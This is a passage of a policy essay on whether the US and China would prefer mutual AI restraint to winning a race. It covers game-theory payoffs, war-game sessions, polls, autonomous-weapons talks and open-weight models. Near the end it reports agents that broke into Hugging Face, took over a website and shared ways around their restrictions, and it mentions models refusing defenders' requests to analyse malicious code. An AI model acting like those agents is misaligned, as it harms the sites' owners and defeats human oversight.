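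The November rule attempts three things that an inspected agreement would also require: defining what counts as a significant amount of computing power, counting chips across linked data centers and finding out who is using them. The United States could therefore develop working methods for monitoring an AI treaty without having wanted one. A government determined to win would develop them too, because they help it enforce the controls that slow its rival.

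American testing of American models has a similar limitation. The National Security Agency's benchmarks are classified, so Beijing could not use the results to verify that a model was safe or that a laboratory had stopped at an agreed level. Conner notes that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, and that outsiders did not know whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even the exchange of test methods that Bessent has promised China could be awkward to carry out on the most important models.

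Congress has also provided far less money for AI testing than for chips. In 2024 it allowed the Commerce Department to spend up to $10 million on its new AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The CHIPS Act provided more than 5,000 times as much. Part of the center's work now depends on the companies it examines. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models, staff to work alongside the testers and significant computing power for the tests.

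China's registration system lets its own regulator, but not the United States, see what Chinese companies are doing. Either government could take a small step to give the other more visibility. Washington could apply its proposed chip tracking to one large American data center and let Chinese inspectors see the results, or Beijing could invite American testers to watch a security assessment. Inspecting a single data center would reveal few secrets and would not prove that there were no others. But the offer would be some evidence that a government preferred mutual restraint, because one determined to win would have little reason to get its rival used to inspections.

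## Simulations, interviews and opinion surveys

Neither government has had to decide whether to keep or break a deal to slow down AI, but people playing their roles in a game have. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. Three of the researchers helped design the game and ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

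Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, which it can do in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The teams are racing toward "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll determines whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending.

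Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, from think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance. The list of groups has no category for government officials, and none of the in-person games took place in mainland China.

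### How restraint arose and failed in the game

Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one party with a lot of AI research capacity cheated.

Teams that paused before anyone reached artificial general intelligence often avoided a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such caution "perhaps less realistic." Talks that began near the end of the game, under time pressure, usually failed. No team with a finished system ever held it back because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about the dangers of AI, and those playing companies had often spent the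 game telling governments how much safety mattered.

In quite a few games, the trailing side also attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team seized TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan because it needed computing power.

The secret choice between complying and cheating does not by itself show whether players prefer mutual restraint (R) to winning alone (T), because they did not know what the others had chosen. A team that cheated may have wanted to win alone, or may only have expected someone else to cheat. To tell these motives apart, the facilitator would have to tell one team that all the others had complied and then ask it to choose.

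The rules also encouraged cheating. Each team had its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. A player who cheated to win may only have been following the ranking of outcomes that the designers wrote into the game, much as the students in Yoder and Haynes's experiment responded to the payments they were offered. Players also couldn't punish cheating at the end of the game, because there were no more rounds.

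The teams' refusal to delay a finished system is even weaker evidence about whether they preferred mutual restraint (R) to winning alone (T). Often several teams finished on the last turn, so a team that waited could expect a rival to deploy anyway. As in Tan's model, it was choosing between an open race (P) and holding back alone (S).

### What the facilitators concluded

Running the game made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried about a race, and especially about a war started by the losing side. They came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that the winner will leave other countries' systems of government alone. Although they say they are strongly committed to Western values, they also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states.

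This kind of agreement raises S in the stag hunt by making losing less terrible. In the first stag-hunt example, raising S from 0 to 1 lowered the confidence a government needed in its rival from two thirds to one half. If the agreement also lowered T from 3 to 2.5, because the winner could do less with its victory, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. But the winner would have to keep its promise once nobody could force it to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this would take unprecedented cooperation, including outside oversight of how each country builds its most sensitive systems.

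They also report that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is poor evidence about Beijing and mostly shows what Western AI specialists think of China, since most players came from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable playing Western roles. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

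The evidence from the 43 games comes largely from the facilitators' memories. They filled in a written record for only 17 games, and they do not count how many agreements the players made or how many held. The people drawing the lessons had also designed the game and judged the players' moves.

Players face no real consequences when they lose the world on a dice roll. A real leader might be more careful with a dangerous system, or more afraid of being beaten, so it is hard to say which way the lack of stakes biases the results. Serving officials would know better than students how their governments make decisions, but they would have just as little to lose in a game.

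### Officials in private

Private conversations with officials partly avoid the problem that public statements are made with an audience in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken on background with President Biden's senior officials. The journalists said that, in private, every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch."

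That suggests the Biden administration's concern about China was real, whatever it said in public. But the remark only compares leading with being beaten (T > S). The quotation also doesn't identify the officials or the questions they answered. Officials who brief reporters on background expect their views to be published, so they may still have been trying to influence someone.

Experts are easier to question than officials, but the questions often don't cover how governments rank mutual restraint against winning alone. The survey of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues used, for example, was about the danger of AI. Sheehan and Zhuang's work on Chinese views of a slowdown is more relevant, though the specialists they describe may have little influence on Xi.

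A more useful survey would ask officials what they would advise if inspectors had confirmed that the other country had stopped training models above an agreed size. Even then, an American official might say "stop" to seem reasonable or "continue" to seem tough, and a Chinese official might repeat the government's position. Anonymity would help only if the officials believed that their answers could not be traced to them.

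### What a poll question compares

Polls ask about AI and China in several ways, and most of the questions do not compare mutual restraint with winning.

| Question | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | Nothing specific, since it leaves out China |
| Should the United States have stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | Roughly S against P |
| Should the United States pause if China pauses too? | R against whatever the respondent thinks would happen otherwise, probably P |
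| Would you rather that both countries paused, or that China paused while the United States went on and won? | R against T |

Support for a conditional pause would therefore count against deadlock, but only the last question separates the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt.

### Americans on slowing down

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, found that 64 percent held this view, including 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compared five national polls from the same year and found that between 55 and 77 percent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*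 (2026) reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop.

A pause is popular when the question describes it as temporary. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked 1,509 adults about pausing work on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place." Two thirds supported the pause and 16 percent opposed it. The question did not mention China, so some respondents may have imagined every country pausing and others only American companies.

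An older poll question came closer to measuring support for mutual restraint. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that technology leaders had called for a pause "world-wide," then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69 percent supported it. But YouGov did not say in the final question that other countries would take part, and its introduction mentioned more than 1,000 supporters of the pause and no opponents.

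Support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Sixty-three percent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory safety standards. Similarly, someone who prefers a joint pause to an unregulated race might still choose an American victory over the pause.

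### When the question mentions China

Some pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution against the race with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, in which a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported in December that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll favored careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances "to stay ahead of countries like China."

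Taken literally, the Change Research answers imply that most voters would rather hold back alone than race (S > P), the opposite of what Vance and Trump have said. That preference would rule out a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. But stricter rules are much milder than a halt, and some voters may doubt that they would make the United States lose its lead.

Some voters may also think the United States has no lead to lose. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 31 percent of men thought China was more advanced in AI and 18 percent thought the United States was. Among women, the figures were 41 and 7 percent. People who think their country is behind have another reason to want both sides to stop, as a trailing government does.

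In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the American lead but choose safety when the two conflict. However, these voters were choosing between domestic rules and competitiveness, so they could put safety first at home and still prefer an American victory to a shared pause.

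Winning does not seem to be most Americans' first concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. T may therefore be lower for the public than for the president. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

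Mentioning China can also change people's answers. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, 19 percent of Americans preferred policies that allowed rapid AI development. After they considered that China might become the world leader in AI, that share rose to 33 percent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. Politicians who talk about the race may therefore be creating some of the public demand to win it.

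### Trust, treaties and the missing question

The same poll found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI development. This measures trust, not how Americans rank the outcomes, and some of these people might welcome a deal with good inspections.

Inspections themselves might be unpopular. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 American citizens, found that 53 percent thought American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies. Ten percent thought they should, compared with 39 percent for medical research. Letting Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory is different from sharing research, but a president would probably have to explain the difference to the public.

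An international treaty is a clearer case of mutual restraint. CISSM (2025), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, reported in August that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. They apparently prefer a ban to an open race in these weapons (R > P). American diplomats opposed binding rules in Geneva in 2026, so the public's view did not decide the government's position. Voters may care more about other issues, or they may see no party that would handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do so.

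None of these polls gave Americans a choice between a joint pause and a world in which China paused and the United States won. The Fox News question came closest to including victory as an option, but its alternative was for the United States to be careful, with no promise that China would be careful too. At most, the polls suggest that Americans are willing to give up some speed, and perhaps some of the lead, for safety.

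Public opinion in China is harder to measure, though researchers can ask Chinese citizens about AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States. It measured support for military AI, which doesn't show whether people prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. People who oppose military AI might still want their country to win, and people who support it might accept a joint limit.

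Chinese respondents may also hesitate to contradict the government, particularly if a question asks whether Beijing should accept limits it has not endorsed. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half of them get a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agree with it. Such a survey could show what Chinese citizens want, but Xi and the Politburo would not have to follow public opinion.

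## How preferences differ by issue

Governments' preferences about AI restraint probably vary by activity. Even a poll asking whether both countries should "hold back on AI" would get muddled answers, because one person might be thinking of missile launches and another of new medicines. The table compares eight possible limits, roughly from the easiest to accept to the hardest. The rankings are judgments based on what each government has said and done.

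| Limit on both sides | Cost of holding back | Gain from pressing on alone | Can the rival see a breach? | Likely ranking | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decides to launch nuclear weapons | Almost none at present | A faster response to an attack | Not before a launch | R > T and R > P | Fairly high |
| No public release of AI that helps people make biological weapons | Some lost research and sales | Almost none | Yes, by testing the released model | R > T and R > P | Fairly high |
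| Prompt warnings of AI accidents | Embarrassment, perhaps exposed secrets | Secrecy, plus the rival's warnings | Only if the damage spreads | R > P; R and T close | Moderate for R > P, low for T |
| Common safeguards against loss of control | Time and money | Somewhat faster progress | Only with access to laboratories | R > P; T uncertain | Low |
| No public release of AI that greatly helps hackers | Sales, influence, tools for defenders | Users around the world | Yes, but too late to recall the model | R > P; T uncertain | Low |
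| No AI-directed hacking by the governments themselves | Intelligence and a weapon | The rival's secrets | Seldom with certainty | T > R; P uncertain | Moderate |
| A human approves every target of an autonomous weapon | Speed, and use where radio links fail | An advantage in battle | Hardly ever | US: T > R, probably P > R. China: probably T > R | Moderate for the US, low for China |
| No frontier models above an agreed capability | Growth, military strength and, for the US, its lead | Possibly a decisive lead | Large data centers are visible, but not what they train | US: T > R, perhaps P > R. China: unclear | Moderate for the US on T > R, otherwise low |

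The judgment about governments' own hacking rests on their long record of spying on each other, which neither has offered to end.

Ranking the issues by how easily a breach can be detected gives a different order. Launch systems are among the hardest to inspect, yet the 2024 nuclear pledge is the clearest promise the two governments have made about AI. A promise needs little checking if neither side has much reason to break it. Verification matters more where T is close to or above R.

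### Keeping dangerous models from third parties

Terrorists with an engineered virus would threaten Shanghai as much as New York, and neither government would gain by helping them. Analysts told ABC News that terrorist attacks aided by AI could endanger both countries. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, discusses the two sides' shared concern about biological and cyber risks. Xiao lists the growing abilities of non-state groups among cross-border dangers.

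Both governments have acknowledged the biological danger. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. China's AI Safety Governance Framework has warned since its first version in 2024 that AI could help people without expertise make biological weapons. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he proposed joint work against misuse.

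They have still not announced a joint rule on AI and biological weapons. On the day of that White House meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to begin filling a "leadership vacuum" on the subject. It warned that perceptions of capability may drive the risk more than capability itself. For example, a government might start its own weapons program if it wrongly believed its rival was using AI to design pathogens.

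Washington has been more specific about hacking. According to *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, American officials wanted to use the coming talks to seek cooperation in monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had also floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. The agreements announced later that month did not include this proposal.

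The same agenda included officials' fear that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. Beijing has as much reason as Washington to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it has no obvious reason to regret having one itself, and an end to distillation would slow its companies down. Raising these complaints in the same talks makes a deal on criminal use harder, because Beijing may suspect that the real aim is to keep Chinese models behind.

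Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the main difficulty. Users can remove their safeguards, and developers cannot recall a released model. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the 10 most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed.

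The two governments partly agree on open models. Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech, and the US AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish open models. Washington seems to object more to the world's reliance on Chinese open models than to open models in general. When Bessent complained about dangerous models, for example, he was referring to Chinese ones.

Defenders also use these models. Hall reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American ones had refused to analyze some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models.

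Stoica's objection to holding back alone does not rule out holding back together, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that criminals need only one dangerous open model, so the harm to each country is the same whether one country releases such a model or both do. A country that releases alone gains 1 unit of sales and influence. If both release, each gains 0.5, and a country that holds back while its rival releases loses 0.5.

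| Harm to each country | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −2.5 | −3.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Deadlock |
| 3, with an 80% chance that someone in a third country releases such a model anyway | −2.4 | −2 | −2.5 | −3.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A country that holds back alone always gets its worst outcome, because it suffers all of the harm and also loses influence. But when the harm is 3 and nobody else can build a model that causes it, both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning, and each needs to be only about one-third confident that the other will hold back. A government could therefore want a joint limit on models that help people make a virus but reject one on models that help people write spam.

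The last row is a serious problem for a deal between only two countries, but less so for the newest capabilities, since most frontier companies are American or Chinese. A two-country limit might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a year or so, giving software companies time to repair the flaws models with that capability can find.

A published model is unusually easy to check because anyone can download it and test what it can do. But after publication the harm may be impossible to undo, so the threat of retaliation in the next round deters less. A useful agreement would have to require testing before release, and each government would have to trust the other's tests or see the results.

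Hacking ability is also hard to separate from general ability. A company can leave certain virology papers out of a model's training data and still have a good programming assistant. It is much harder to build a model that programs very well but cannot find security flaws, because programmers need to find flaws to fix them. A strict limit on hacking ability could therefore become a limit on frontier models, which both governments would be much less willing to accept.

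### Autonomous weapons

The United States opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes an American working paper dated November 4, 2026, which proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that non-binding rules are easier to update, and that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians."

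If autonomy does protect civilians, a strict treaty could make war worse even if every country obeyed it. That is an argument for deadlock (P > R) that better inspections would not address.

An older American argument against a treaty leaves more room for a deal. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Washington feared a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in the countries that complied. Part of this concern is the fear of complying while others cheat (S), which a government with the stag-hunt ranking could share. Biden's State Department said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument.

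The administration's conduct suggests that its objections go beyond cheating. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising a draft on the last day of talks in Geneva that September. They removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, the words "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision on ethics. The draft was not binding, so the United States could have accepted it without giving up any weapons.

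Human review would slow an army down. IANS also cites an earlier Washington Post report that an Anthropic chatbot helped the American military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person working around the clock would have had about a minute and a half to check each target. Ten people dividing the list would have had about 14 minutes per target, which might be enough for a building that intelligence officers had watched for months but not for a truck on the move.

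The Pentagon is also reorganizing for autonomous warfare. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of warfare. Two months later, officials were setting deadlines for the new command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Planning a major headquarters for autonomous weapons suggests that the US government doesn't expect to restrict them soon.

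China sounds more favorable to limits. Its arms control ambassador, Li Song, once told a UN weapons review that great powers should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," the South China Morning Post reported. The Foreign Ministry has said such systems should remain under human control.

The ban China has proposed is very narrow, however. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has all five of these characteristics:

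- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China's proposed ban covers only autonomous weapons that have all five characteristics it lists. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets would not be banned if an officer could call it back, or if it attacked only soldiers and so did not kill indiscriminately. Few generals would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could attack their own troops and they could not switch it off. For weapons it considers acceptable, China wants each country to decide on its own measures.

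*China's position on autonomous weapons* calls this definition an extremely high threshold for regulation. It also reports that Chinese delegates do not consider the definition narrow, because they think weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they are sincere, China wants to prevent weapons it expects a rival to build first, which is a fear of S. Either way, the proposal would require China to give up very little.

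China's position had not become much stricter by November 2025. In its *Working paper* (2025) for a meeting in Geneva, China supported a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns, and did not call for a ban. China probably prefers a unilateral lead to a strict rule on human approval of targets (T > R). It is harder to say whether China would prefer such a rule to an open race.

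At the review conference a year later, most of the visible resistance came from Russia and the United States. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes negotiators replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate". By then, the text no longer promised a binding treaty. The conference produced a two-year mandate to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither Løvold nor JURIST blames China. But when every country has a veto and Russia is sure to use its own, China can support talks without much risk that they will bind it.

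A strict treaty would also be hard to enforce because governments do not agree on what it would cover. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. The United States told the UN in 2024 that governments had come to expect different things from the talks because they disagreed about which weapons were being discussed. The Future of Life Institute (2024) suspects that some governments insist on a definition because they don't want a treaty at all. Even if that is true, they have a point, because an inspector cannot report a breach without knowing what counts as one.

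### Loss of control and frontier capability

A government could want to prevent loss of control but oppose limits on frontier AI, though people often treat the two goals as the same. It could require laboratories to test their models, keep them on secure computers and be able to shut them down, while still letting them build the most capable models they can. In a remark at the September summit quoted by ABC News, Xi said AI development should always be "under human control," but he did not call for a limit on capability.

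The United States and China can both adopt safeguards and continue the race as long as the safeguards keep working as models improve. If the safeguards stop working above some level of capability, the only reliable way to keep human control is to stop below that level, and a government that wants control has to decide whether it would give up winning to keep it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly accepted that the safeguards will fail, so neither has had to make that choice.

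This also limits comparisons with shared natural hazards. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Y. Tony Yang, 2026) proposes a different model for cooperation from arms control. The pathogen comparison fits a system that has escaped control, since either can hurt the country it came from. But a superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be more like a missile that nobody else had, and a government that expects to keep control will think of it that way.

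The accidents of 2026 gave the United States a reason to fear its own systems. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and posted roughly 18,000 messages there, sharing ways to get around their restrictions. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, notes that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in either incident. This affects the comparison of R with T because an American victory would not remove a danger that comes from American laboratories.

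OpenAI's Sam Altman slowed his company's development in September and said that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness," according to ABC News. But within about a week of OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face attack, American officials were urging the other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, The Jerusalem Post reports. They may have thought these accidents too small to justify new rules, and a much worse one could still change their minds. So far, though, the accidents do not seem to have moved the US government toward limiting frontier AI capability.

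The United States still seems to value a lead enough to prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, at least under the current administration. There is less evidence about China, which has never led at the frontier, so nobody has seen what it would do with a lead. Its refusal of American chips shows that it is more concerned about dependence than speed.

### Do governments give up only what they do not want?

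One explanation for many of these cases is that governments accept limits when the forbidden act would bring them little advantage. This fits the nuclear pledge, Nixon's decision on biological weapons, and China's proposal on autonomous weapons, which is modeled on a 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. That protocol still let armies use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, which are far more useful to them.

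The explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon has little value is that governments agreed to ban it. An analyst needs a separate measure of value, such as budgets, military plans or new headquarters. By that measure, the evidence on autonomous weapons supports the explanation, because the Pentagon is investing heavily in them and US diplomats refuse to limit them.

It explains less well why American diplomats in Geneva removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable. Every army wants such weapons, so the requirement should have been easy to accept. Governments sometimes refuse a limit they could easily meet because they expect it to lead to stricter ones. Washington may have worried that courts or rivals would later use such vague wording against it, or that any agreed text would lead to a binding one.

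Biological misuse is a larger exception. Neither government wants terrorists to have AI that can design a virus, and keeping it from them would require little sacrifice. That makes a joint rule possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will work for one, and there still isn't one. Officials who have a few hours with their rivals may discuss chips, tariffs and Taiwan rather than a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

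Governments have also accepted limits that required substantial sacrifices. The Future of Life Institute cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals could negotiate during the Cold War. These are weak examples of sacrifice by the superpowers, since the first let them keep their nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union broke the second. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better example. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles that their militaries had wanted enough to build, though each side also gained a great deal from the destruction of the other's.

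The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let inspectors visit bases and watch missiles being destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such inspections, and the United States, which had little use for the weapons, complied better than the Soviet Union did. How little a government gives up therefore seems to matter most in agreements that nobody can check. Governments can agree to give up something valuable if they get enough in return and can see that the other side is complying, but even then the deal may not last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

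### From easy issues to hard ones

If governments mostly agree to limits that require them to give up little, their record of agreements is a poor guide to whether they would accept limits that require them to give up more.

The step from nuclear launches to other weapons is the closest thing to a test of whether agreement on an easy issue leads to agreement on a harder one. So far it has not. Less than two years after the 2024 nuclear pledge, American diplomats in Geneva removed a requirement for humans to review ordinary targets chosen by AI. China's position on autonomous weapons looks much the same in its papers from before and after the pledge. However, two years is a short time in arms control, and the Shenzhen understanding could still lead to something more exact.

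Xiao favors starting with narrow issues because working on them helps officials and experts get to know each other and misunderstand each other less. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency happens. These are good reasons to talk even if the talks never lead to a pause.

But talks also serve a government that wants to win. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Both sides therefore have reason to attend but say little, so a long series of meetings might build less trust than it appears to.

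An agreement to test open-weight models for hacking and biological risks before release would be a better sign of willingness to accept mutual restraint than another promise about nuclear launches, because both governments would visibly give something up to prevent a danger they share. A Chinese company might have to delay a popular model, and an American one might have to show foreign testers how it measures dangerous abilities. If both governments kept to the agreement when it delayed an important release, that would be some evidence that they could accept a harder limit.
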